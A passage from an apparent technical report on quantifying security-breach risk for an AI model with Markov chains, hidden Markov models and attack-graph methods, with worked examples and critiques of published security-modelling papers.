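Afful-Dadzie and Allen (2014), in *Data-Driven Cyber-Vulnerability Maintenance Policies*, did this for decisions about patching. They used a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on an action chosen at each step. They considered both Bayesian and non-Bayesian versions of the probabilities, for organisations with limited data. Karbowski and colleagues report that Afful-Dadzie and Allen calculated the variance of each policy's cost as well as its expected value, and displayed both on a box plot. A patching policy that is cheaper on average may have a much wider spread of possible costs. The method also estimates how much money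 an organisation would save by collecting more data. This estimate is a better basis for deciding when to stop collecting data than a fixed target such as 738 visits, because a probability doesn't need to be measured more precisely if no plausible value of it would change the decision.

Another approach replaces each entry with a lower and an upper bound. The model then represents every matrix whose entries lie within the bounds and whose rows sum to 1. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of model in runtime monitors, programs that estimate the risk of a safety violation while a system is running. The monitor reports the highest risk under any of these matrices, so the reported risk is never lower than the risk under the true matrix, provided the true matrix lies within the bounds.

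The bounds start almost as wide as possible, for example at 0.01 and 0.99, and each has a strength that works like a number of earlier observations. When n new observations of a state include k moves to a given next state, each bound becomes

(strength × old bound + k) / (strength + n)

With a strength of 10, the 40 exposed weeks and 2 breaches move the bounds from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.042 and 0.238. If the new frequencies fall outside the old bounds, the rule uses a smaller strength for the bound they contradict, which gives old data less influence. Skurka and colleagues prove that the bounds converge on the true probabilities as data accumulate. The bounds are not confidence intervals, though, and the lower bound of 0.042 excludes a breach probability of 0.02, which the Wilson interval from the same data allows. The upper bound matters more for a cautious monitor, and here it is well above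 Wilson's 0.165.

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulations, including a plane landing on a runway with ground traffic and one robot tracking another. In a robot test, a monitor that used single-number probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor that used ranges almost always overestimated it. Ranges helped most in a test with situations that rarely occurred in the training data, where the single-number model sometimes assigned low risk to a very dangerous sequence. Security breaches are also rare, so this result is encouraging, but none of the tests involved an attacker.

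The guarantee depends on having the right states, because the ranges account for limited data but not for a poor choice of states. In a snakes-and-ladders test with some of the variables withheld, even the monitor with ranges underestimated the risk for some sequences.

The researchers also directed new simulation runs towards situations where the range of possible risks was still wide. In one test, this was as accurate as undirected sampling but explored about two-thirds as many states. A company could do something similar by deliberately making a test copy of its assistant vulnerable and recording how quickly staff fix it. That would provide good data on repairs, but the chance of a breach would still depend on how real attackers behave.

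### Estimating states that nobody observes

All the methods so far require someone to know which state the assistant was in, at least for the weeks in the data. A hidden Markov model needs only signals such as alerts, so its states can describe the assistant's actual condition, including attacks that nobody has found. It has a transition matrix, a set of starting probabilities and an emission matrix, which gives the probability of each signal in each state. The following values are invented:

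| Actual state | Quiet week | Week with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (S) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Exposed (E) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Breached (B) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Suppose the assistant was in E last week and there is an alert this week. Before the alert, the probabilities of S, E and B were 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Multiplying each probability by the chance of an alert in that state gives 0.03, 0.07 and 0.03, and dividing by their total of 0.13 gives 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23. The alert raises the probability of a breach from 5% to 23%, but exposure without a breach is still more likely.

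Repeated signals can be informative even when a single one is ambiguous. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car sensor that returns the same "icy" reading whether the car is on an icy road or has left the road. After a dry reading and one icy reading, the chance that the car has left the road is 1 in 10. After a second icy reading, it is 13 in 22.

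Emission matrices can be much larger. *Attack Prediction using Hidden Markov Model* (Dass, Datta and Namin, 2021) models attacks that trick people into harmful actions, such as tapping a disguised button, using a matrix with 11 hidden attack stages and 13 events visible to the victim. Liu and colleagues based their emission matrix on two assumptions. The first is that a scan is equally likely to miss a computer in any state, usually because the computer is switched off. The second is that a faulty scan can report a lower severity than the true one but never a higher one. The first assumption is doubtful, because a computer that is often off may also miss its patches.

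If neither the transition matrix nor the emission matrix is known, the Baum–Welch algorithm can estimate both from a record of signals y₁ to y_T. Writing bⱼ(y) for the probability of signal y in state j, it works as follows:

1. Guess the starting probabilities πᵢ, the transition probabilities pᵢⱼ and the emission probabilities bⱼ(y).
2. Work forwards through the record. Let αₜ(i) be the probability of the signals up to week t together with state i in that week. Begin with α₁(i) = πᵢbᵢ(y₁) and continue with αₜ₊₁(j) = [Σᵢ αₜ(i)pᵢⱼ]bⱼ(yₜ₊₁).
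3. Work backwards. Let βₜ(i) be the probability of all later signals, given state i in week t. Begin with β_T(i) = 1 and continue with βₜ(i) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼbⱼ(yₜ₊₁)βₜ₊₁(j).
4. Combine the two. Given the whole record, the probability of state i in week t is γₜ(i) = αₜ(i)βₜ(i)/L, and the probability of a move from i to j after week t is ξₜ(i, j) = αₜ(i)pᵢⱼbⱼ(yₜ₊₁)βₜ₊₁(j)/L. Here L is the probability of the whole record, which equals the sum of α_T(i) over all states.
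5. Re-estimate. The new pᵢⱼ is the sum of ξₜ(i, j) divided by the sum of γₜ(i), both over weeks 1 to T − 1. The new bⱼ(y) is the expected share of weeks in state j that had signal y, and the new πᵢ is γ₁(i).
6. Repeat from step 2 until L stops rising.

Step 5 applies the count formula to fractions of transitions instead of whole ones. If the record ended with the alert in the example, that week would add 0.54 to the count of stays in E and 0.23 to the count of moves from E to B.

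No round of the algorithm can lower L, but the process can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Skurka and colleagues describe methods based on Baum–Welch as highly sensitive to their starting assumptions, so an analyst should run the algorithm from several starting points and compare the results. The algorithm also sorts weeks into three groups using only the signals, so the group that the analyst labels "Breached" may instead be weeks in which a filter raised many false alarms. Fixing the state in weeks where investigators have confirmed it reduces this risk.

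### How undetected breaches bias the counts

Companies that count transitions directly usually assume that no breach occurred in a week when none was recorded. *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (Sharvit and Mandel, 2026) analyses the equivalent mistake in medical records, where a disease that nobody tests for appears to be absent. If there are no false alarms, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the probability of detection.

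Suppose the assistant's true chance of moving from E to B is 0.05 and the company detects 60% of breaches. In 1,000 exposed weeks, about 50 breaches will occur and the company will record about 30. The other 20 weeks will look like continued exposure, so the estimated row for E is 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03.

More data cannot correct for unrecorded breaches. With 4,000 exposed weeks and 120 recorded breaches, the Wilson interval runs from 0.025 to 0.036, which is narrow but excludes the true value of 0.05. Smoothing does not help either, because it only adjusts for small samples.

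Detection that varies over time can make a past breach appear to raise the risk of another. Suppose the company catches 45% of breaches in ordinary times but 90% after a recorded breach, because it then examines its logs more closely. The recorded breach rate will be twice as high after a recorded breach even if the true risk has not changed. An analyst might conclude that the Markov property has failed and add a "recently breached" state to explain a pattern caused by the closer log checks. Conversely, Sharvit and Mandel show that if past events do raise the risk, incomplete but uniform detection makes the effect look smaller, because the group with no recorded event includes cases with undetected events.

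The company cannot tell from its breach records alone how many breaches are missing from them. Sharvit and Mandel recommend estimating the true rate from a plausible range of detection probabilities. If the recorded rate is 0.03 and the company thinks it detects between 40% and 80% of breaches, the true rate is between 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375 and 0.03/0.4 = 0.075. The company can narrow that range by hiring testers to break into the assistant without warning its security staff, and measuring what fraction of the intrusions the staff notice. This will still overestimate the detection probability if real attackers hide better than the testers do.

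## Computing overall risk from the matrix

A company can use its matrix to estimate the share of time the assistant will be in breach, the expected time until the first breach, the probability of a breach this year, and the expected cost of breaches. Each estimate needs its own calculation, and the results can seem contradictory. The assistant in the example spends 0.7% of its time in breach, but if it starts in S, it has a 16.6% chance of at least one breach in its first year.

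### Share of time in each state

If the matrix never changes, the long-run share of time in each state settles at a fixed value. These shares are the stationary distribution, π. They add up to 1 and satisfy πP = π, because another week must leave them unchanged. For E and B this means

π_E = 0.05π_S + 0.35π_E
π_B = 0.05π_E + 0.50π_B

The first equation gives π_E = π_S/13 and the second gives π_B = π_E/10. The shares are therefore in the ratio 130 : 10 : 1, or 92.2% for S, 7.1% for E and 0.7% for B.

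By the same figures, about one in 141 assistants in a large fleet of similar ones would be in breach on a given day. An assistant's starting state makes little difference after ten weeks. One that is in breach today has only a 0.8% chance of being in breach then, almost the same as the long-run share.

### Mean time to the first breach

The mean time to security failure is the expected time before the system first enters a failure state. To calculate it, the analyst makes B absorbing and keeps only the transitions among the transient states, S and E. These form the matrix Q, with rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.35). The t-th power of Q gives the probability of being in S or E after t weeks without any breach so far. Adding up these probabilities over all weeks gives the expected number of weeks in each state, which is the fundamental matrix:

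N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of I − Q are (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.60, 0.65). To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the diagonal entries, reverse the signs of the other two and divide everything by the determinant, which is 0.05 × 0.65 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0025. The result is:

| Starting state | Expected weeks in S | Expected weeks in E | Total before first breach |
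|---|---|---|---|
| S | 260 | 20 | 280 |
| E | 240 | 20 | 260 |

An assistant that starts in S takes 280 weeks, or 5.4 years, on average to reach its first breach. It becomes exposed 260 × 0.05 = 13 times on average, and each exposure has a 0.05/0.65 = 1 in 13 chance of ending in a breach. Starting in E shortens the average time to breach by only 20 weeks, because the company repairs most exposures before they lead to a breach.

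The stationary distribution provides a check. In the original matrix, a breach lasts an average of two weeks before the assistant returns to S, so a full cycle averages 282 weeks. The assistant therefore spends 2/282, or 1/141, of its time in breach, as before.

The fundamental matrix can also give the expected cost before the first breach. *Avoidance Markov Metrics and Node Pivotality Ranking* (2018) restates the formula, which multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by the cost per visit and sums the results. If every exposed week cost 2,000 in extra staff time, the company would spend an average of 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 before the first breach.

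The mean time to a breach is 280 weeks, but the standard deviation is 278 weeks, and half of all assistants that start in S would have a breach by week 195. The mean alone can easily mislead a manager, who may think the assistant is safe for five years.

The mean is also valid only if the matrix stays the same for years, and a company's model, tools and attackers are unlikely to stay the same for 5.4 years. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015), which models an attacker's route through a network, recalculates its matrix every day because the age of a vulnerability affects how easily attackers can exploit it. The fundamental matrix for a given day then gives the expected time if that day's conditions lasted indefinitely. It is reasonable to use this time to compare two designs, but not to predict the date of a breach.

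### Probability of a breach by a given date

For a decision about the coming year, the finite-horizon failure probability is more useful. The row of Qᵈ for the starting state adds up to the chance of getting through d weeks without a breach, so subtracting that sum from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

| Weeks | Starting in S | Starting in E |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 6.75% |
| 26 | 8.5% | 15.0% |
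| 52 | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| 104 | 30.8% | 35.8% |
| 260 | 60.5% | 63.4% |

These are the probabilities that a breach has occurred by a given date, whether or not the company has since recovered. An assistant that starts in E has a 6.75% chance of a breach within two weeks but only a 4.25% chance of being in breach at the end of the second week, because the company may already have cleaned up a breach from the first week.

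*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, gives a version of the formula for chains with more than one absorbing state. The probability of reaching a chosen outcome within d steps is the starting state's entry in

(I − Qᵈ)NR

where R lists each transient state's one-step probability of that outcome. As a check on the algebra, the paper compared the long-run version, NR, with simulations of 500 random chains at each of five sizes, the largest with 500 transient states. Every error was below its threshold of 5%. The test confirms the calculation but not that any real system follows such a chain.

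In the example, NR is 1 from both starting states, because an expected 20 weeks in E with a 0.05 chance of breach each week gives one expected breach. A breach is eventually certain here, as in any finite chain where B is the only absorbing state and the system can reach it from every other state, so the eventual probability does not help compare systems. Dhodapkar and Pishori likewise found that every AI agent in their model would violate safety if it ran unsupervised forever. Within five steps, however, the probability of a violation was 46.3% from the state they call mild and 29.5% from the one they call critical. The probability is higher from the mild state because that state has a 13% chance per step of jumping straight to a violation.

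Finite-horizon calculations can also allow the matrix to change. Suppose that after 26 weeks the company gives the assistant a new tool, which raises the chance of moving from E to B from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers the chance of staying in E to match. The analyst multiplies 26 copies of the old Q by 26 copies of the new one, in that order. The chance of a breach within the year rises from 16.6% to 23.2%. The analyst still has to guess when the change will come and how large it will be, but only for changes within that year.

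### Expected loss

Expected harm, the measure of risk that Banerjee and Raju use, needs a stated period as well as a cost. Suppose each breached week costs the company 100,000. In the long run the expected annual loss is

52 × (1/141) × 100,000 ≈ 36,900

The first-year figure for an assistant that starts in S is slightly lower, about 35,200, because reaching a breach from S takes at least two weeks.

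Few years will have a loss close to the average of 36,900. An assistant that starts in S has an 83.4% chance of finishing its first year with no breach and no loss. If there is a breach, the average loss for that year is about 212,000. A company can use the 36,900 to decide how much to spend on prevention, but to decide how much cash to hold in reserve, it needs the 212,000 and probably also the chance of an even worse year.

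The calculation assigns the same cost to every breached week. Some costs, such as notifying customers, occur only once per breach, so the analyst should multiply these by the number of new breaches a year. The example has 52 × (10/141) × 0.05 = 0.184 new breaches a year, so a one-off cost of 50,000 adds about 9,200 to the annual loss.

### Carrying uncertainty through

The figure of 280 weeks looks precise, but it depends on the E-to-B probability, whose 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.0138 to 0.165. If e is the E-to-B probability, the E-to-S probability stays at 0.60 and the chance of staying in E takes up the difference, the mean time from S is

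20 + 13/e weeks

At the lower end of the interval, the expected time to a breach is about 960 weeks, the chance of a breach within 52 weeks is 5.1%, and the long-run annual loss is about 10,800. At the upper end, the figures are about 99 weeks, 40.7% and 103,200. A company that reports only the central figures is claiming far more than its records can support. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) warns about this kind of "unwarranted precision".

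Another method is to draw many possible E rows from the Dirichlet distribution and calculate the mean time for each. With the flat prior and the 40 exposed weeks, the average E-to-B probability is 0.07. Using the average row gives a mean time of 201 weeks, but averaging the mean times from the drawn rows gives 291 weeks. The second figure is higher because rows with a very small breach probability produce extremely long times. Reporting a range avoids choosing between these two averages.

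Both methods allow for uncertainty only in the E row. They still assume that the chance of a direct move from S to B is zero. If the weekly chance of that move were 0.001, and the chance of staying in S fell by the same amount, the mean time would drop from 280 weeks to 222. The effect is large because the assistant spends most of its time in S. At 0.06, roughly the upper bound after 52 sound weeks without a direct breach, the mean time would be 17 weeks. The assumed zero could easily matter more than any of the probabilities the company has estimated.

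### Which control matters

To find out which control is worth paying for, the analyst changes one transition probability at a time and recalculates the overall risk. Each row below also adjusts the probability of staying in the same state so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

| Change to the matrix | Mean time to first breach from S | Chance of a breach in 52 weeks from S | Long-run annual loss |
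|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 weeks | 16.6% | 36,900 |
| E to B doubled, to 0.10 | 150 weeks | 29.0% | 68,400 |
| E to B halved, to 0.025 | 540 weeks | 9.0% | 19,200 |
| S to E halved, to 0.025 | 540 weeks | 9.0% | 19,200 |
| E to S raised from 0.60 to 0.80 | 360 weeks | 13.2% | 28,700 |
| B to S raised from 0.50 to 0.75 | 280 weeks | 16.6% | 24,600 |

Doubling the E-to-B probability cuts the mean time by slightly less than half, because the assistant still takes 20 weeks on average to become exposed for the first time. Halving the chance of exposure has the same effect as halving the chance that attackers exploit an exposure, so a manager could choose whichever is cheaper, perhaps more testing before each update or tighter limits on what the assistant can do. Faster repair helps less. Even if the company fixed every exposure within a week unless a breach came first, the mean time would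 rise only to 420 weeks.

Faster recovery does not improve the first two measures, but it cuts the annual loss by a third. A manager who looked only at the mean time to failure would see no reason to pay for it. In practice, a single control may change several entries. Better monitoring, for instance, could speed up both repair and recovery, in which case the analyst should change both rows together.

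For a matrix with hundreds of states, recalculating everything for each possible change is tedious. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a first-order formula for screening small changes to an agent, and the same reasoning applies to the mean time here. The predicted loss in mean time is the increase in the E-to-B probability multiplied by the expected weeks in E (20) and by the expected time to a breach from E (260 weeks). For an increase of 0.001, this predicts a loss of 5.2 weeks, close to the true 5.1. For an increase of 0.05, it predicts 260 weeks, twice the true 130. The paper's error bound would apply here only to changes smaller than 1/280 (about 0.0036), so the formula is useful for ranking entries but not for judging a major new control.

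*Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) warns that long-run shares can also be sensitive to very small changes in the matrix. Suppose the weekly chance of recovering from a breach was 0.01. The assistant would then spend 26% of its time in B. If the true chance were 0.001, the share would be 78%, although the two matrices differ by only 0.009 in the bottom row. An error that is negligible compared with 1 can be large compared with the entry itself. In studying how such changes affect the stationary distribution, Solan and Vieille define a new measure of closeness between transition matrices in *Perturbed Markov Chains* (2018).

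### Comparison with Bayesian-network risk models

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a different approach to quantifying AI risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that an analyst should first set out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) turns this into a procedure. For a misuse scenario, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

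The procedure represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. Experts estimate how these probabilities would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given set of benchmark tasks. They give a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. The analyst then draws random values from distributions fitted to these answers to produce a range for the annual loss.

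*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. Where both groups made estimates, the humans predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The report advises against using its exact figures for decisions, which seems right given that disagreement.

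Murray and colleagues considered Markov models for the final calculation in their methodology paper. They say these models make time to failure and repair explicit, but require many states, as well as probabilities that people rarely observe. Because they had little data and a horizon of one year, they chose a network that does not change over time. The number of states is little problem for a three-state chain, but the lack of data is clearly a problem for estimating the E-to-B probability.

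A chain adds the order and duration of events. The assistant in the example becomes exposed and recovers about a dozen times before its first breach, and the time it spends exposed affects the risk. In SaferAI's networks, arrows cannot form a loop, so an assistant cannot return to an earlier state, and repetition is included only as a number of attempts per year. The cyberattack models also leave out how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks, while a chain has entries for repair and recovery that the analyst can change.

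On the other hand, the chain does not contain causes or attackers. Its 0.05 for a move from E to B combines amateurs, criminal groups and states, and the matrix alone cannot show what would happen if a new AI model helped only the amateurs. A scenario model can supply that entry. Suppose that in an exposed week amateurs have a 0.02 chance of breaching the assistant, a criminal group 0.02 and a state 0.01. If the three act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

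1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.049

and the mean time to a first breach is 284 weeks. If AI doubles the amateurs' chance to 0.04, the combined probability rises to 0.069 and the mean time falls to 209 weeks. Independence is doubtful here, since all three may use the same published attack, and a Bayesian network can represent that shared cause before the result goes into the matrix.

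## How information security has used these models

In the early 1990s, security evaluators had no equivalent of the mean time to failure that engineers quote for a pump or a disk drive. In *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues sought a measure of how well a system resists attack, meaning how far users could expect it to stay free of breaches in given conditions. The security levels then in use reflected, at best, the extent of the safeguards that designers had built in, so a system with a high level could still be breached every month.

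Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, in *On measurement of operational security*, suggested measuring the rate at which breaches occur, or the probability of completing a "mission" without one. Both can be calculated from a transition matrix. In the S/E/B example, the long-run rate is 0.184 new breaches a year, and an assistant that starts in S has an 83.4% chance of getting through its first year without a breach.

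The analogy with reliability is weak in one respect, because reliability models usually treat faults as independent random events with known distributions. In *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche accept this assumption for hardware faults and, roughly, for most software bugs, but reject it for attacks. Time may also be the wrong scale, because a year without attacks gives little evidence about how secure a system is. In *Towards operational measures of computer security: Experimentation and modelling*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward. According to *Information Assurance*, no method for quantifying the security of a whole system had been widely adopted more than ten years after Littlewood and colleagues' paper.

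### Intrusion-tolerant systems

An intrusion-tolerant system is designed to keep working even when some attacks get through. A state model suits such a system because the system's response matters as much as the attack. In *Characterizing intrusion tolerant systems using a state transition model* (2001), Goševa-Popstojanova, Wang and colleagues thought that earlier detection research had concentrated too much on known, well-defined attacks. *Modeling and quantification of security attributes of software systems* addressed how to quantify the security of an intrusion-tolerant system, using one called SITAR as an example.

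Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004), in *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems*, treated security as a quality of service to be measured alongside availability. They used a semi-Markov process and calculated the mean time to security failure (MTTSF) from its embedded chain, which records the order of the states but not the time spent in them. If Vᵢ is the expected number of visits to state i before the first failure and hᵢ is the mean length of a visit, then

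MTTSF = Σᵢ Vᵢhᵢ

On average, an assistant that starts in S makes 13 visits to S, lasting 20 weeks each, and 13 visits to E, lasting 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 weeks each. The total is 260 + 20 = 280 weeks, the same as the fundamental matrix gives.

The formula uses only the average length of a visit to each state. A company that needs only the MTTSF therefore doesn't have to know whether repair times follow a Weibull or a log-normal distribution, as long as it has the correct average times and transition probabilities. However, the distribution does affect the chance of a breach within a year.

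How long a system stays in a state may be linked to which state it enters next. The longer an exposure lasts, the more time attackers have to use it, so slower repair should raise both the time spent in E and the probability of moving from E to B. An analyst who models slower repair by changing only one of these inputs will underestimate the danger.

### Pricing insurance for a power grid

A recent semi-Markov model includes that link. Pan, Lakshminarayana and Konstantinou (2025) used it in *Cyber Insurance Design for Load Variation and Load Curtailment in Distribution Grids* to price insurance for an electricity grid operator. In their scenario, an attacker hijacks large numbers of high-power devices and changes their demand all at once, which forces the operator to buy expensive electricity or cut customers' supply.

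The model has five states: Good, Vulnerability, Detection, Containment and Failure. An attack moves the grid from Good to Vulnerability. If the operator detects the attack, the grid passes through Detection and Containment and returns to Good. Otherwise it goes to Failure and then back to Good. The time to detection and the time to failure each follow a Weibull distribution, in which the probability that the event has happened by time τ is

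F(τ) = 1 − exp(−(τ/λ)^β)

where λ sets the scale and β the shape. Whichever event comes first decides the next state, so slower detection automatically makes failure more likely.

Public data on this kind of attack are scarce, so Pan and colleagues took their Weibull parameters from studies of general IT security, including a survey of incident-response teams, a dataset of network intrusions and research on how long companies take to restore IT services. They used these parameters to calculate a failure probability of 3.98%.

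That figure is hard to reproduce. As printed, the time from attack to failure has a scale of 0.7 hours and a shape of 400, so failure would come almost exactly 0.7 hours after an attack began. Detection typically takes about 1.9 hours, so nearly every attack would succeed and the grid would spend about 19% of its time in Failure. If the scale and shape columns were accidentally swapped, detection would usually come first, and the grid would spend about 2.6% of its time in Failure.

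Another problem is that Pan and colleagues interpret the calculated long-run share of time spent in Failure as the chance of an extreme event within an hour. The two can differ a lot. The assistant in the S/E/B example spends 0.71% of its weeks in B, but the chance that a new breach begins in a given week is 0.35%, because a breach lasts two weeks on average.

To estimate the cost of an attack, the researchers simulated a standard test grid with 118 connection points and added solar panels and batteries. The grid normally cost about €62,300 a day to operate. The insurance covers costs above the value at risk, a threshold set so that costs have only a small chance of exceeding it. The premium depends on the tail value at risk, which is the average of the losses beyond that threshold. The premium was about €3,500 when demand varied at random and about €14,100 when attackers could push the grid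 to its worst possible cost. The estimated failure probability was 3.98% in both cases, so the assumption about what attackers could do quadrupled the premium.

According to the paper's abstract, swings in demand of up to 30% can double the daily cost. But in its results table, the cost rises by at most 22.8% for swings of that size, and by at most 40.2% when individual loads vary by up to 50%.

### Tracking an attack through alerts

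Security teams monitoring a network need to know its current state, which long-run averages don't show. Årnes and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, driven by intrusion alerts, to assess network risk in real time. Each alert changes the probabilities of the hidden states. The risk figure is the sum of each state's probability multiplied by its cost, so it changes as alerts arrive.

The earlier example of an alert shows how sharply the expected cost can change. Suppose an exposed week costs the company 2,000 and a breached week costs 100,000. For an assistant that was in E last week, the expected cost this week is 0.35 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,700 before any signal arrives. An alert raises the probabilities of E and B to 0.54 and 0.23, and the expected cost to about 24,200. Nearly all of the increase comes from the higher probability of a breach.

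Real alerts can come from several attacks at once. *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate model for each known type of attack. The hidden states are the stages of the attack, such as scanning the network, breaking into a machine and installing malicious software. The signals are alerts from Snort, a program that checks network traffic against a set of rules. Analysts estimate each model's probabilities from recorded alerts of a similar attack, and the Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of stages behind a new series of alerts.

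A single alert can belong to more than one attack. In one of the paper's examples, a ping (a message that checks whether a machine responds) is a signal in both an attack on a database and an attempt to guess passwords. An attacker could mix two attacks to hide how far the more serious one has progressed.

Shawly and colleagues proposed two designs to deal with this. The first gives each model an extra signal for alerts that belong to another attack, and allows only the lowest stage to produce it. This keeps training simple, but a single unrelated alert sends the estimate back to the lowest stage, however far the real attack has gone. The second design sorts the alerts by attack before passing them to the models, which seems safer as long as the sorting is accurate.

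No public dataset contained mixed attacks of this kind, so the researchers made their own by changing the times and network addresses in DARPA 2000, a set of recorded alerts from two multi-stage attacks. The alerts were therefore more realistic than purely invented ones, but the researchers chose how to mix the attacks. A new type of attack would also have no model, which is a serious limitation for AI systems while attackers are still inventing methods.

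### Attack graphs and vulnerability scores

An attack graph shows the possible routes an attacker could take through a network. Each node is a stage of an attack, and each arrow is an action that takes the attacker to another stage. Software can generate the graph from a description of the network and its known vulnerabilities, so a company can have one even if it has never seen an attack on its network. The graph gives an analyst the states and the permitted transitions, but not their probabilities.

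Abraham and Nair (2015), in *Predictive Cyber Security Analytics Framework*, took the probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an open standard for rating how serious a software vulnerability is. They used the part of the score that describes how easy the vulnerability is to exploit:

e(v) = 20 × AV × AC × Au

AV reflects where an attacker must be to reach the vulnerability, AC how complicated the attack is, and Au whether the attacker has to log in. A flaw in Oracle's Java software, for example, had values of 1.0, 0.71 and 0.704, giving the maximum score of 10.0. The probability that an attacker in state i next exploits vulnerability j is that vulnerability's score divided by the total for all the vulnerabilities available from i:

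pᵢⱼ = e(vⱼ) / Σₖ e(vₖ)

The attacker's goal is an absorbing state, so the fundamental matrix gives the expected number of steps needed to reach it.

#### Why a score is not a probability

The entries of this matrix are not necessarily good estimates, even though each row sums to 1. One machine in Abraham and Nair's example network has a Linux vulnerability with a score of 3.4 and a Microsoft Office vulnerability with a score of 8.6. If these are an attacker's only options, the formula gives probabilities of 3.4/12 = 0.28 and 8.6/12 = 0.72. Halving both scores would leave these probabilities unchanged, although both vulnerabilities would be harder to exploit. If the company fixes the Office vulnerability, the probability for Linux rises from 0.28 to 1, even though the network is safer.

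This happens because the formula divides up attacks that are assumed to go ahead, and has no entry for an attacker who fails, gives up or gets caught. At best, the 0.72 is the chance that an attacker who exploits one of the two chooses Office. Abraham and Nair also say that the attacker picks the vulnerability with the best chance of success, but such an attacker would choose Office every time, not 72% of the time.

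A score also has no time period. A vulnerability rated 10.0 is easy to exploit, but the score alone can't be used to predict whether anyone will exploit it this week, this year or ever. That depends partly on how many attackers want what it would give them access to. The overall CVSS severity score is even less like a probability, because it also includes the damage a successful attack would do.

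To estimate the 0.05 in the E row of the example from vulnerability scores, a company would need records of what happened to similar vulnerabilities. For instance, it could group past vulnerabilities by score, take those between 8 and 9, and use the share that attackers exploited within a week as the probability.

#### Letting the scores change with age

A vulnerability usually becomes easier to exploit after someone publishes a working method. Abraham and Nair represented this by multiplying each score by a weight that depends on t, the number of days since disclosure:

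F(t) = 1 − (0.00161/t)^0.26

The estimate of the probability that a working exploit is available by day t comes from earlier research on the life cycle of vulnerabilities. The matrix was recalculated every day, which makes the chain non-homogeneous.

The weight is 0.81 after one day, 0.92 after 30 days and 0.96 after a year. Most of the change happens within the first day, so later daily updates make little difference. If an attacker can choose between a day-old vulnerability and a year-old one with the same score, the newer one gets a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.50. If both are the same age, the weights cancel out. F(t) gives a probability for a specific time, but dividing by the row total discards most of that information.

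Abraham and Nair applied the method to an illustrative network of four machines and six vulnerabilities, in which the attacker starts at a web server and wants full control of the fourth machine. The expected number of steps to reach that goal rose over 150 days. They interpret this as meaning that the attack takes fewer steps and less effort, but it should mean the opposite. They also suggest that a security team could consider the network safe for the next 50 days while the expected number of steps stays above a threshold of 4.86. But each step in this chain is one exploit, which could take a minute or a month, so staying above the threshold does not guarantee that the network is safe for any given period.

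They then simulated 2,000 attacks. The most common route had three steps at the start and four after 300 days. The simulation used the same matrix to choose each move, so its results illustrate the matrix's behavior and are not evidence of how real attackers behave.

#### Adding defence and recovery

Le and Hoang (2018), in *Security threat probability computation using Markov Chain and Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, start with a model much like the S/E/B example. A cloud computing system is secure, under threat or in failure, and it can recover from either of the last two. They also leave out a direct move from secure to failure, because they say such a collapse mainly follows a natural disaster. This argument is weaker for an AI assistant, which an attacker might breach with a method nobody else has seen.

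They found it difficult to get data even for three states, and noted that companies often do not disclose how they recover. Their final model therefore omits recovery and the return from the threat state to the secure state. It also replaces the single threat state with twelve from a list by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and calculates the probability of reaching failure through each.

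Le and Hoang say that the probability of moving from secure to threat can represent the overall chance after the defenders have done their work. An analyst who leaves repair out of the model then has to include its effect in that one probability, and the effect can be large. If the company in the example never repaired an exposure, and the other probabilities of leaving a state stayed the same, the mean time from S to the first breach would fall from 280 weeks to 40.

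### Services that depend on each other

Attack graphs describe routes through one network, but a failure can also spread between organisations. Karbowski and colleagues built a model for Poland's National Cybersecurity Platform, which simulates how critical services affect one another. In their main example, a hospital and an electricity supplier each have three states, and the supplier's state affects the hospital's probabilities but not the other way round.

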